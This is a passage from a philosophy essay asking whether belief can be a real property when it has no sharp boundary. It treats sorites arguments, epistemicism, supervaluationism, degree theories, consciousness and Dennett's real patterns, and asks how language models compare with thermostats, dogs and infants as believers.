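The most serious objection to all these arguments is that a model's apparent beliefs depend too much on the prompt. The model may write something different if a user asks it to play a flat-earther, insists that a correct answer is wrong, or adds some irrelevant text. If small changes in the context can replace a belief, perhaps the model never had it.

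Not all of these changes count against belief. If a user adds a patient's new test result and the model changes its estimate, it is doing what a believer should. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats the effects of context in general as changes in how strongly the model believes something, given what it has read. A model playing a flat-earther may not have changed any belief, for the reason that Steele and colleagues' cup suggests.

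If a paragraph unrelated to the periodic table makes a model name the wrong element, the model is neither responding to new evidence nor acting. *Illusions of Confidence?* found a milder form of this effect. People also answer survey questions differently depending on the wording, and no one concludes that they have no opinions. So this instability is evidence against particular beliefs, and the evidence is stronger the more easily the model abandons them. A fact that the model keeps stating under every kind of pressure except a direct request to pretend is a good candidate for a belief, unlike one it abandons after an unrelated remark.

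Role-play can still make this sorting difficult. A user who insists that cobalt comes before iron may be giving evidence, since people sometimes know better, or may be setting up a game. If the model then agrees, it can be unclear whether its belief has changed, it is playing along, or it has only written what people in such conversations tend to write. We could usually find out with a person by watching what she did after the conversation, but a model without a memory does nothing afterwards.

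### Better than an infant and worse than a dog

A language model can be placed somewhere between a thermostat and a human being only if all three can be ranked on a single scale.

A capable model is far better at inference than an infant. A five-month-old seems to register that a toy is under a cloth but doesn't use this to get it. Given a description of the toy, a model can correctly answer questions about where to look, what will happen if someone moves the cloth, and where a person who missed the move will search. It can also correctly answer that Anna thinks the cup is blue. This is easier than the test that three-year-olds usually fail, because the text states Anna's belief, while the children have to work out what the boy believes from what he saw.

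Even stability isn't a single scale, since a model can be less stable than a dog in some respects and more stable in others. Malcolm's dog takes the cat to be up the oak. An irrelevant noise might distract him, but it wouldn't normally make him take the cat to be in the kennel. If he learns today where his owner keeps the biscuits, he will probably go there tomorrow. A model that learns the same thing in one conversation has lost it by the next, unless someone gives it the text again. Yet the model retains the information that Paris is in France from one conversation to the next, which no dog does.

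Someone could still rank infants, dogs and models as believers by deciding how much weight to give inference relative to stability. But two people who agree about everything the dog and the model do could choose different weights, so that one ranks the model above the dog and the other ranks it below. Schwitzgebel made a similar point about Juliet, arguing that no single number could describe how close she comes to having a particular belief.

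Language models do form series among themselves. Among Smolin and Wilder's nine models, the more capable ones are more predictable. Training gives a much finer series, because a network changes by small adjustments to its parameters, and researchers can save a copy at any point. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic we use to add hours on a clock. At first it memorised the examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. Then it gradually acquired a general method, and later lost the parts that stored the examples. For a while it had some of both, so there may be no exact adjustment at which it stopped remembering and started calculating.

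The first step of the argument from continuity needs a clear believer. The series from a fertilised egg to an adult ends with one, but the series from an untrained network to a language model can't provide one, because the trained model may still be a borderline case.

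## Whether a difference without a sharp boundary can be real

None of the series so far has a point at which belief clearly begins. The argument from continuity needs its third step to conclude from this that belief is not a real property. According to that step, if being a believer were a real property, some neighbouring pair would contain one believer and one non-believer. The same kind of reasoning would imply that many things besides belief are not real.

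### The first mammal

Dennett has several times used a short argument about mammals, which he adapted from Sanford's *Infinity and vagueness* (1975). Gustafsson (2023), in *Dennett's prime-mammal objection to the consequence argument*, sets out Dennett's version, which goes roughly like this:

1. A mammal's mother is always a mammal too.
2. The number of mammals that have ever lived is finite.
3. So if a single mammal ever lived, its mother was a mammal, and so was her mother, and so on without end. That contradicts 2, so there have never been any mammals.

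If we replace "mammal" with "believer", we can conclude that there have never been any believers. Similar reasoning leads to the conclusion that there are no adults, because everyone who is an adult now was already an adult a second ago, but nobody has been alive for infinitely many seconds. We can also conclude that nobody is bald. A bald man would still be bald if he had one more hair, so if we kept adding hairs one at a time, he would be bald with a full head of hair, which is absurd.

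Anyone who accepts this reasoning about belief and rejects it about mammals owes us an account of the difference between them.

Dennett was responding to an argument that we have no free will if the distant past and the laws of nature fix everything we do. He replied that a choice can be up to me because the recent events that led to it were up to me, and so on, "not to infinity, but far enough back". Gustafsson thinks the comparison with the mammal argument fails. The mammal argument is a sorites argument because it depends on a long chain of small steps, whereas the laws and the distant past, if they settle what I do today, settle it directly. The argument from continuity also depends on such a chain, so Gustafsson's objection doesn't defend it against the same comparison.

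Most people who think about the mammal argument reject its first premise, that every mammal's mother was a mammal. (Gustafsson notes that Aristotle rejected the second premise, but biologists can't.) But nobody can point to a mammal whose mother wasn't one. Sanford replies that when a word is vague, a generalisation like the first premise can fail to be true even though it has no clear counterexample. So a finite series need not have "any definite first member".

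There is also a more direct reason to reject the premise that every parent of a believer is a believer. It implies that if you are a believer, so was each of your single-celled ancestors, and anyone who finds that incredible has grounds for denying the premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the logician George Boolos with noticing that premises of this kind imply absurd claims as well as plausible ones. We may overlook the absurd ones because we hear the premise as a rule of thumb, like "people have ten toes", which one person with eleven toes does not refute.

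### Accepting that there are no people

In 1979, the philosophers Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler used sorites arguments to deny that ordinary things and persons exist. Unger argued that removing one atom from a stone, as gently as possible, never seems to leave us without a stone. But if we keep removing atoms, we eventually have none left, and so no stone. He concluded that there was never a stone. The same reasoning applies to a person if we remove one cell at a time.

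In *Why There Are No People*, Unger invents a word, "nacknick", and imagines teaching it to someone by showing them an object with an irregular shape. The learner is told that there is no particular limit on the shapes of nacknicks, but that many objects differ substantially from them and so are not nacknicks. If no small difference ever matters, these instructions conflict, because enough small differences add up to a substantial one. Nothing could satisfy both instructions, so there are no nacknicks. Unger thinks that many of the words we learned as children, including "person", are just like "nacknick". Someone might object that we are surer that people exist than we are of any premise in a philosophical argument. Unger can reply that the trouble lies in the rules for our words, which we follow without examining them.

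This argument is better than it looks, but its instruction that "there is no particular limit" is ambiguous. It might mean that no small difference ever matters, or only that there is no particular shape at which nacknicks stop. A parent who tells a child to come home before dark has not named a minute, but has not said that one more minute is always all right either. Unger needs the first meaning, and it is far from clear that anybody learning "person" or "stone" agreed to it.

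Even if Unger is right, his argument gives us no special reason to doubt that beliefs are real, because it also applies to stones, tables, dogs and people. Some people deny that beliefs are real in order to contrast them with something more respectable, such as the state of a person's brain. They can't use Unger's argument, because "brain" is vague too. *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) gives having a brain as an example of a property that rests on something graded and so has borderline cases.

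### One hundred and one systems

Suppose we have 101 systems numbered from 0 to 100. System 0 is a thermostat, system 100 is an adult human, and each differs only slightly from its neighbours. Systems 0 to 39 are clearly not believers, systems 60 to 100 clearly are, and the ones in between are borderline cases. (The numbers are invented.)

If the system just below any believer is also a believer, then system 99 is a believer because system 100 is. Applying this premise a hundred times leads to the conclusion that a thermostat has beliefs. Theories of vagueness differ over what is wrong with this argument.

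### A boundary nobody can find

*Epistemicism* is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries, and that vagueness is our ignorance of where they are. If the first believer is system 51, then step 2 of the argument from continuity is false, because system 51 has beliefs and its neighbour, system 50, does not.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson explains why we could never find this out. Knowing something requires more than being right by luck. But a person who judged that system 51 was a believer would be right by luck, since they would have said the same about system 50, which looks no different but isn't a believer. Knowledge therefore needs a margin for error, so we can know that system *n* is a believer only if system *n* − 1 is one too. We couldn't work out the boundary from how people use the word "believer" either. On Williamson's view, it depends on the habits of a great many speakers,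 and predicting it is like forecasting the weather months ahead.

Epistemicism also explains why step 2 seems true. The first believer could be any of the 21 systems from 40 to 60. If they are equally likely, each has about a 5 per cent chance of being the first believer, so it is reasonable to say of any particular pair that the boundary isn't there. But one of the 21 must be the first believer, so it is a mistake to treat the 5 per cent chance as zero for all of them.

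Many philosophers find it hard to believe in a hidden boundary. If there were one, we should be able to wonder where it lies, but nobody hopes that the first believer was system 51 rather than system 52. Hartry Field similarly denies that a rational man can fear he has just become old. It also seems miraculous that our rough use of a word should pick out one system from a hundred. Williamson answers that a boundary can exist without anyone drawing it. If nothing makes it true that a system is a believer, then it is false that it is one, which puts the system on the non-believers' side of the boundary.

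Someone who believes in hidden boundaries can accept step 3, but this doesn't help the anti-realist. On this view, belief has a sharp boundary between two neighbouring systems, and baldness and childhood have sharp boundaries too. The boundary would also have little to do with how real belief is. If English speakers had used the word "belief" slightly differently, the boundary might have fallen at system 52, with no change in any of the systems.

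### A boundary at no particular number

According to *supervaluationism*, nothing settles exactly where the boundary is, but there are limits on where we could reasonably put it. Suppose the first believer could be any system from 40 to 60, which gives 21 admissible ways to make "believer" precise. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and neither otherwise.

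"System 80 is a believer" is true, since system 80 counts as a believer wherever we put the boundary. "System 50 is a believer" is true on the 11 sharpenings that put the first believer somewhere from system 40 to system 50 and false on the other ten, so it is neither true nor false. "System 50 is the first believer" is true on only one sharpening, but "some system is the first believer" is true on all of them, and therefore true. Step 2 is false on every sharpening, and therefore false, even though no particular pair of systems makes it false on all of them.

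This seems like a trick to some critics. The supervaluationist asserts that there is a first believer, then adds that she doesn't mean there is really a sharp threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a worry about honesty.

The same worry has a technical version. We normally accept the principle that the sentence "system 50 is a believer" is true if system 50 is a believer, and that its denial is true if system 50 isn't. A supervaluationist agrees that system 50 either is a believer or isn't. It seems to follow that one of the two sentences is true, which she denies. She therefore has to give up either that principle or her claim that truth means truth on every sharpening.

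David Lewis treated vagueness as ambiguity on a very large scale. On this view, the word "believer" is ambiguous between 21 precise properties that nearly coincide. An adult human has all of them and a thermostat has none. That difference is objective, even though there is no fact about which of the 21 is *the* property of being a believer. In a dissertation on vagueness and the mind, Michael Ryan Perkins argues that there are no vague properties. This need not count against real beliefs, because on Lewis's view the word is vague but the properties are precise.

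The conclusion that no single property is belief is much weaker than the conclusion that there is no difference between the systems we credit with beliefs and those we don't. An anti-realist might say that the weaker conclusion is her point, and that if 21 properties are equally good candidates, there is no such thing as belief. Unger could likewise have used supervaluationism to explain why talk of children is useful while still insisting that there are none. But someone could deny on the same grounds that there are mountains, and the land would still be higher in some places than in others.

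### Believing to a degree

*Degree theories* allow sentences to be more or less true, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, system *n* is a believer to degree *n*/100. System 100 is a believer to degree 1, system 50 to degree 0.5, and the thermostat to degree 0.

On a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a sentence of the form "if A, then B" has a truth value of 1 unless B is less true than A, in which case its value is 1 minus the difference. "System 70 is a believer" has a value of 0.70 and "system 69 is a believer" has a value of 0.69, so "if system 70 is a believer, then system 69 is a believer" has a value of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. Every other step down the series has the same value. Each step is so nearly true that we don't notice anything wrong, but a hundred drops of 0.01 take us from clear truth to clear falsehood.

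On this theory, step 2, the claim that no neighbouring pair divides believers from non-believers, is only half true. On the usual rules, "A and B" is only as true as the less true of its parts. System 51 is a believer to degree 0.51, and "system 50 is not a believer" is true to degree 0.5, so "system 51 is a believer and system 50 is not" is true to degree 0.5. The same claim about any other neighbouring pair is no truer than that. "Some pair divides believers from non-believers" is therefore half true, and so is its denial, which is step 2. In standard logic, step 2 is equivalent to the premise that took us down the series, but on this theory that premise is almost true.

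If truth comes in degrees and "system 50 is a believer" is half true, the theory's rules make "system 50 is a believer and system 50 is not a believer" half true as well, though most people would call that a plain contradiction. It is also unclear what could make a system a believer to degree 0.43 rather than 0.44, so the theory seems to replace one sharp line with many. Mark Sainsbury complained that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A defender can answer that a polygon does approximate a circle better as mathematicians add sides. This is a fair defence of the numbers as a model, but then we shouldn't read much into any one of them. The problem is worse than usual for belief, since people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether a dog or a language model is closer to being a believer.

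A degree theory also doesn't imply that a thermostat with one extra part believes a little. That result comes from setting the degree of belief at *n*/100. We could just as well give every system up to 40 a value of 0 and every system from 60 up a value of 1, with steps of 0.05 in between. The value then falls from 1 to 0 through twenty small losses instead of a hundred, and nothing near the thermostat believes to any degree.

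A degree theorist can reject step 3. Something can be real and vary in amount, as heat does, and nobody expects a series of gradually hotter things to include two neighbours where the first is not hot and the second is.

### Whether the middle has edges

Supervaluationism and degree theories both have a problem at the edges of the borderline region. If system 39 is clearly not a believer and system 40 is a borderline case, there is still a sharp boundary, now between the clear non-believers and the borderline cases. Defenders can reply that "admissible" and "borderline" are themselves vague, which is probably right, but then they are using vague words to explain vagueness. Epistemicism avoids this problem, which is one reason some philosophers accept its hidden boundaries.

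The philosopher Diana Raffman predicted that people who sort a series of very similar items will switch category and then keep using the new one for as long as they can, even if they go back through the series. She tested this with two psychologists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the results supported her prediction. Someone going up our series might start saying "believer" at system 55 and then, on the way down, keep saying it until system 46. People who judge like this have no fixed boundary to find by introspection. They give the same answer for two neighbouring systems when they compare them, so step 2 seems obvious to them.

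This removes one reason for thinking that belief isn't real, though it doesn't prove that it is. Schwitzgebel distinguishes properties that are sharp at every level from properties that sort things into kinds but depend on something that varies by degree. A number is either exactly 4 or it isn't, whereas baldness depends on how many hairs a man has and how thick they are, and there is no best place to draw the line. Step 3 is plausible for the first sort and false, or harmless, for the second. Schwitzgebel adds that nature has few truly sharp borders.

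A more promising test of whether a property is real is whether the things that have it are really alike. Zimmerman (2020), discussing Lewis's idea of a natural property, observes that naturalness also comes in degrees, and that being a mammal guarantees some objective similarity. We can ask whether believers resemble one another in a comparable way, but we can't answer that by looking for the first believer.

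### Consciousness as a hidden boundary

A boundary can exist even when there seems to be none. For example, an anatomist can find where a snake's tail begins by following the ribs down until they stop. Perhaps belief has a boundary of this kind and we have been looking at the wrong features. Fodor thought the boundary was the ability to respond to things like crumpled shirts, and Davidson thought it was language. Consciousness is another candidate.

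A state is conscious, in the relevant sense, if there is something it is like to be in it. There is something it is like to pinch the back of your hand, but nothing it is like for your visual system to work out the shape of a cup from the light reaching your eye. The argument is that only conscious creatures have beliefs and consciousness has no borderline cases, so there is a first believer in the series, or at least a sharp line below which nothing has beliefs.

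The claim that consciousness has no borderline cases is very natural. The review of *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares consciousness to a light, since a dim light is still definitely a light. If there is anything at all that it is like to be a snail, however faint, then the snail is conscious.

In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), Michael Antony sets out four conditions that we have to meet to conceive of borderline cases of anything, and argues that we can't meet all of them for consciousness. As Schwitzgebel explains it, we can conceive of borderline baldness by imagining a row of men with less and less hair, but nothing corresponds to the hair in the case of consciousness. If we try to build up a conscious state from ingredients such as a point of view, each ingredient already involves consciousness.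 We could use brain cells instead, but we can't work out from our concept of consciousness how many are enough, or even whether brain cells are what matters.

Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, has a more elaborate argument. He first claims that whenever something is a borderline case of a word, there is a description of it that shows a sufficiently competent speaker why. If we learn that Al is 5 feet 10 inches tall, in a room of ordinary European men, we can see what makes him a borderline case of "tall". Simon then tries to find such a description for "conscious" and fails:

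- **Physical descriptions** don't work if zombies are conceivable. A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary creature that is physically just like a person but has no experience at all. However much we know about the workings of a slug, or of a brain that is falling asleep, our grasp of the word "conscious" doesn't rule out that the thing described is a zombie. A zombie is clearly not conscious, so the description hasn't shown us a borderline case.
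- **Descriptions of experience** don't settle the matter either. Someone in a listening test hears fainter and fainter sounds until she isn't sure whether she heard anything. That is compatible with there being a last sound that she definitely heard, and with her not knowing which it was.
- **"Borderline case of consciousness"** is no use, because it merely asserts that the case is borderline and doesn't show why.

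Since he thinks every borderline case must have a description that works, Simon concludes that consciousness has no borderline cases.

### Against a sharp start to consciousness

Schwitzgebel sees only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line separates the conscious from the rest, or there are borderline cases. He finds the first two highly counterintuitive but does not rule them out. He thinks people who accept either of them may well still have to choose between a sharp line and borderline cases. Someone who thinks that every electron is conscious, for instance, still has to say which combinations of particles are conscious. Schwitzgebel then argues against the sharp line.

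Most scientific theories tie consciousness to something that comes in degrees. According to one popular family of theories, a state is conscious if its information is available widely enough across the brain for use in speech, memory and planning. If so, a perfectly sharp line between conscious and unconscious states would require an exact threshold of availability, and the theories give no reason to expect such a threshold.

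A defender of the sharp line might compare consciousness to ice. Water cools gradually and then freezes, though even freezing takes time. But many things change together when it freezes, so that we can stand on it or cut it into blocks. Schwitzgebel finds no similar set of changes that always happens at the right point when people fall asleep or wake from an anaesthetic, as a fetus develops, or as we go from one species to the next. If consciousness switches on without much else changing, it seems to make hardly any difference to what a creature does.

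The other option is that consciousness starts very small. The first conscious creature would then have the least experience possible, perhaps one grey dot. But it is hard to find a suitable creature. A lizard can see quite a lot, so if it sees consciously at all, there is no obvious reason it would see only a dot. The same goes for ants and snails. The search for something simple enough leads to simpler and simpler systems, and Schwitzgebel notes that this sort of reasoning took the philosopher David Chalmers as far as thermostats. That would put the start of consciousness at system 0, so consciousness couldn't separate the believers in our series from the other systems.

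A half-conscious state may still seem impossible to imagine. Schwitzgebel agrees that we can't imagine what it would be like, but thinks we shouldn't expect to, because by definition there isn't definitely anything it is like to be in such a state. If we look at a crowd through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald, we won't see anyone who is borderline bald, but that is because of the filter, not because the crowd has no such people. He suggests that we don't yet fully grasp the concept of consciousness. In 1500, people might well have thought that something could be more or less gold but was either alive or not, yet gold turned out to have the sharper boundary.

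Schwitzgebel also mentions Geoffrey Hall's quite different reply to Antony and Simon, which relies on the logic of vagueness and on how vagueness relates to claims about what we know.

Simon is more open to borderline cases than the title of his paper suggests. He takes seriously the possibility that there are some we could describe only in a vocabulary nobody has developed yet. This is close to Schwitzgebel's point about gold, but the two differ on how much weight to give our present inability to describe such a case. Schwitzgebel's argument assumes that consciousness depends on ordinary natural processes, and he accepts that someone certain that there are no borderline cases could reject that assumption instead. Perkins argues that strong versions of dualism, on which consciousness is something over and above the physical, rule out borderline cases. So a strong dualist may be able to keep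 a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious beings, but she has to accept that it could fall between a mother and a daughter whose brains were almost exactly alike.

### Whether consciousness would be enough

Philosophers also disagree about whether belief requires consciousness. The belief itself need not be conscious, since Sydney keeps her belief about the beer while she is asleep. At most, belief requires that the believer be the kind of thing that is sometimes conscious.

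Whether belief requires conscious experience depends on what belief is. Interpretationists and representationalists can define belief without mentioning experience, though either could add it as a further condition. Schwitzgebel includes experience in his account and treats a system without it as at best an in-between believer. A sophisticated robot with no consciousness could therefore still be a borderline case, which we would not expect if consciousness were the boundary.

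Simon considers the possibility that, because of what our words mean, a creature is conscious if and only if it has a certain kind of mental state that is about something. A borderline case of having such states would then be a borderline case of being conscious. If the states were beliefs, someone could argue from borderline believers to borderline consciousness. Simon answers that a borderline believer would be just as hard to describe as a borderline case of consciousness. That seems too pessimistic if being a believer depends on how many uses a system can make of its information, since we can describe systems that make only a few. But someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness won't accept that description as complete.

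Suppose Antony and Simon are right that belief requires consciousness, and suppose the first conscious system in our series is number 30. Then there is a sharp line below which nothing believes, but we had already agreed that systems 0 to 29 weren't believers. The difficult systems are 40 to 59, which are all conscious on this supposition, and we still can't say which of them believe anything. If consciousness begins at system 50 instead, systems 40 to 49 are ruled out, but system 50 may still be a borderline case for other reasons. Consciousness would give belief a sharp beginning only if the first conscious creature were clearly a believer, and a creature whose whole experience is one faint ache doesn't seem to take anything to be true.

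## What the cases share, and what kind of fact belief could be

Comparing the six cases one feature at a time is easier than ranking them as believers. A system is capable of error if it can take something to be so when it isn't. It revises on evidence if it changes such a state when new information counts against it. "Many uses" means the same information can serve different desires, as with Sydney's belief about the beer. Inference means putting two pieces of information together to get a third, and stability means a state lasts until there is a reason to change it. The last column concerns whether the system has conscious experiences. "Disputed" marks features that people disagree about even when they agree about what the system does.

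| Case | Error | Revision on evidence | Many uses | Inference | Stability | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple thermostat | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Single-celled organisms | Disputed | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Dogs and chimpanzees | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Present |
| Infants with little or no language | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present |
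| Juliet's belief about race and intelligence | Present | Partial | Partial | Present | Partial | Present |
| Large language models | Disputed | Partial | Partial | Present | Partial | Disputed |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The thermostat gets "partial" for stability because it stays in its last state while the temperature is between its two thresholds. Cells get "partial" for revision because *Stentor* stops responding to harmless taps, although this may only be a loss of sensitivity. The consciousness column follows common opinion where there is near agreement, so it leaves out the view of the few philosophers who think thermostats might be conscious.

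The thermostat, the cell and the dog can be ranked in that order, since each does at least as well as the one before it on every feature. Language models don't fit this ranking, and neither does Juliet's belief, which supports more inference than the dog's but is less stable. A dog that thinks the cat is up the oak may therefore be a clearer case of belief than Juliet, a professor who can defend her opinion for an hour.

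There is therefore more than one route from a thermostat to an adult human. Two systems halfway along different routes could have very little in common, so calling both half-believers would tell us almost nothing about either. *The Puzzle of Belief* (Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2023) similarly proposes that there are several ways to believe something, each a different cluster of properties in a multidimensional space.

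### What the Martians miss

Dennett calls his view mild realism. He takes his example of Martian physicists from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Martians can predict everything we do without ascribing beliefs to us, and we are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. Perhaps, then, we are believers only from the point of view of observers as limited as ourselves.

Dennett replies with a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate a vast number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a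 collision at a junction five miles away.

A Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires would think it was magic that the human knew the man who got out at the shop would get back into the car. She knew because many different sequences of movements would have had the same result. If the first shop had been shut, he would probably have tried another. The Martian could calculate that sequence too, but wouldn't see what it had in common with the first.

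Dennett points out a flaw in his own story. A Martian who bets with someone is already treating her as having beliefs and wanting to win. So the Martians must have the idea of a believer, though they might fail to apply it to us.

### How much a pattern saves

The Martian story depends on there being a pattern in what people do, and Dennett (1991) explains in *Real Patterns* what he means by a pattern. He prints six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all six, printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row to form five black bars. It also changed some of the dots at random. The error rate is 1 per cent in the clearest frame, where the bars are obvious, and 50 per cent in the worst, where nobody can see any bars.

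Sending someone a frame by listing the colour of every dot would take 900 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no answer). For the clearest frame, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with different senses might therefore notice real patterns that we miss.

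He doesn't calculate how much each description saves, but a standard formula from information theory lets us do so. The following calculation is an addition to his argument. If the error rate is *e*, the best possible code needs on average

H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂ (1 − *e*)

bits per dot to correct the errors. When half the dots are wrong, finding out whether a particular dot is wrong is like finding out how a coin landed, and takes a whole bit. When only one in a hundred is wrong, long stretches need no correction and the code can deal with them cheaply.

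| Error rate | Bits per dot to correct | Bits for 900 dots | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 0.91 | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 1 | 900 | 0 |

A simple list of exceptions would do worse. Picking out one dot from 900 takes about 10 bits, so at an error rate of 10 per cent, listing the 90 exceptions would take about 900 bits and save nothing. That frame still contains a real pattern, because a better code exists even if we haven't thought of it.

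The pattern fades gradually as the error rate rises, but its strength at each rate doesn't depend on who is looking. So a difference can be objective without having an obvious boundary.

Strictly speaking, Dennett's definition produces a boundary, because describing the bars also takes some bits. If it takes 50 (an invented figure), describing a frame of 900 dots as bars plus errors stops saving bits at an error rate of about 36 per cent. For a frame ten times as large, the limit is about 46 per cent. The boundary depends on how much data we have and what language we describe it in, and nothing important about the dots changes there. If belief has a boundary of this kind, we would learn very little about believers by finding it.

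### Two patterns in one person

Dennett also thinks the same data can contain more than one real pattern. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown finds some regularity in what Jones treats as random error. Both make money, but Brown makes fewer mistakes and has to work harder.

Dennett's account fits Juliet well. Jones might say that she believes the races are equally intelligent but sometimes lapses. Brown might say that she is egalitarian when she debates and biased when she grades. Brown's description is longer, but it predicts when the lapses will happen. Dennett doesn't need to decide which description gives her real belief.

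Dennett goes further and thinks two interpretations of a person could be about equally good overall yet disagree about something important. Brown and Jones, each interpreting Ella, might disagree even about whether she will kill herself. Whoever is wrong can count the mistake as part of his expected error rate, just as the other does when he is wrong about what she will order for dinner. Dennett says nothing deeper would then settle which interpretation was correct. He thinks Davidson overlooked this possibility when he compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which never give conflicting predictions.

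Some interpretations are still better than others. Dennett observes that people have got rich by selling the patterns that astrologers see, but not by betting on them. In *True Believers*, he adds that when there is no fact about exactly what someone believes, that is itself an objective fact.

Fodor thought that if we can see a pattern of beliefs in what people do, there must be a clearer version of it in their brains. Dennett replies that an untidy process can produce a tidy pattern. He made another set of frames by scattering dots more thickly in some places than others. He then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots in a column and gave all three the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges gradually appeared, although nothing in the process specified an edge. He suspects that words sharpen beliefs in a similar way, because we have to report a complicated state of mind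 in a definite sentence.

Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (reprinted in 2011) compares a person, Mary, with two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's. Sally would do the same things as Mary by a completely different method, although her delays and slips might differ. Dennett would ascribe the same beliefs to all three. So for him, the fact that a language model works differently from a brain doesn't by itself count against its having beliefs.

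### What belief has to add

The thermostat shows that a short description isn't always a description of a belief. To show that Dennett's kind of pattern is there, talk of beliefs has to capture something that equally simple descriptions leave out.

His best example of this is a chess player in the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off, and one rule determines what happens next:

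- If exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, the cell will be on.
- If exactly two are on, it stays as it is.
- Otherwise, it will be off.

We know everything about the physics of this world, so we are in the Martians' position. Someone could in principle build a chess computer out of these cells. Predicting its next move from the rule would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. We could instead ask what a sensible player would do, which takes a few seconds and often gives the right answer.

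Compression may still not be the right measure. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way scientists work with data undermines Dennett's usual justification for real patterns. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) offers a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system does have the pattern, a short program should be able to work out the interpretation. This would count against interpreting a crowd's movements as a chess game by using a rule book with a separate entry for every movement. But program length also varies by degrees, so the stricter test doesn't require a sharp threshold either.

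### Belief as a natural kind

Many categories shorten our descriptions, but we don't learn much about a thing from knowing that it belongs to one. A *natural kind* is a category whose members are alike enough that what we learn about some is a good guide to the others. Gold is the usual example, but gold can be defined exactly by its atoms, and belief probably has no comparable definition.

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser model, on which the members of a kind tend to share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. Dogs usually have four legs, a good sense of smell and a bark because they interbreed and have common ancestors. A three-legged dog that never barks is still a dog, but a natural kind can have borderline cases, and a cross between a dog and a wolf may be one.

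Posłajko's *Defending Minimal Non-Realism* contrasts valves with predators. We classify both by what they do. But valves have hardly anything in common beyond what the definition requires, whereas predators seem to share many other properties, perhaps including being rarer than their prey. We can ask whether believers are more like valves or predators in this respect. If something meets our definition of a believer, can we expect it to share any other properties with believers in general?

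In most adults, the features in the table occur together. Someone who learns that a bridge is closed can usually say so, work out another route and remember the closure the next day. A single system for memory and reasoning might explain this. *Cognitive Architectures, Kinds, and Belief* takes roughly this approach. It treats kinds as clusters of causal properties, begins with how human reasoning works, and proposes one reasoning system that can operate consciously or unconsciously.

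Dogs and chimpanzees probably share much of this mechanism with us, since they inherited their brains from our common ancestors. They also show most of the cluster. Infants have the same mechanism at an earlier stage.

Language models are harder to classify because the features combine differently in them, which suggests a different mechanism. If the mechanism does differ, the models might belong to a neighbouring kind, however closely their answers resemble ours.

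But that depends on how abstractly we describe the mechanism. Dennett notes that some regularities persist because they are good design, so systems that improve by trial and error tend to find them. If that sort of pressure keeps the cluster together, evolution and training could be two examples of the same mechanism. Boyd's model doesn't determine which description to use, and I doubt that it could, because biologists and computer scientists may want to group these systems for different purposes.

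The mechanism might also lie outside the believer. In *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, Zawidzki finds little evidence that belief is a kind defined by computations in the brain, but he thinks it could still be a natural kind that social practices maintain. On this view, believing something is like occupying a social role. If Ben tells his colleagues that the bridge is closed, they can expect him to leave home earlier and criticise him if he doesn't. This would explain why people's words and actions usually match. The explanation works less well for dogs, because hardly anyone holds a dog responsible for the consequences of thinking that a cat is up a tree.

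### Trina and Jordan

Schwitzgebel doesn't think that whether someone has a belief should depend on a hidden mechanism. Suppose your friends Trina and Jordan both hate plaid dungarees. They refuse to wear them, feel revolted when they see them and think less of people who buy them. Then you discover that Jordan's mind works completely differently from Trina's. We could say that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous and that Jordan only "schmelieves" it. But we would then want a third word for what they have in common, and we would normally use that word. If you know what your friends like, you can choose their birthday presents without knowing how their minds produce those preferences.

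This is a strong argument against giving everyday belief a definition that fits only human brains, but scientists may still have a use for the distinction between Trina and Jordan. Curry, in *Morgan’s Quaker Gun and the Species of Belief*, suggests that "belief" picks out both the attitudes we ascribe to one another in everyday life and the cognitive states that some scientists study. If he is right, a language model could have beliefs in the everyday sense without having the states that scientists study in humans.

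### Stich on similarity to ourselves

Stich's argument against a science of belief starts with how we say what somebody believes. In the book where he described Mrs T, he argued that we do it by comparing the person with ourselves. If I say she believes McKinley was assassinated, I mean roughly that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead me to say so sincerely. As a result, Stich says in *Reply to Egan*, our ascriptions of content are vague and depend on the context, on who is making them, on how similar the other person's outlook is to ours, and on whether our words refer to the same things as theirs.

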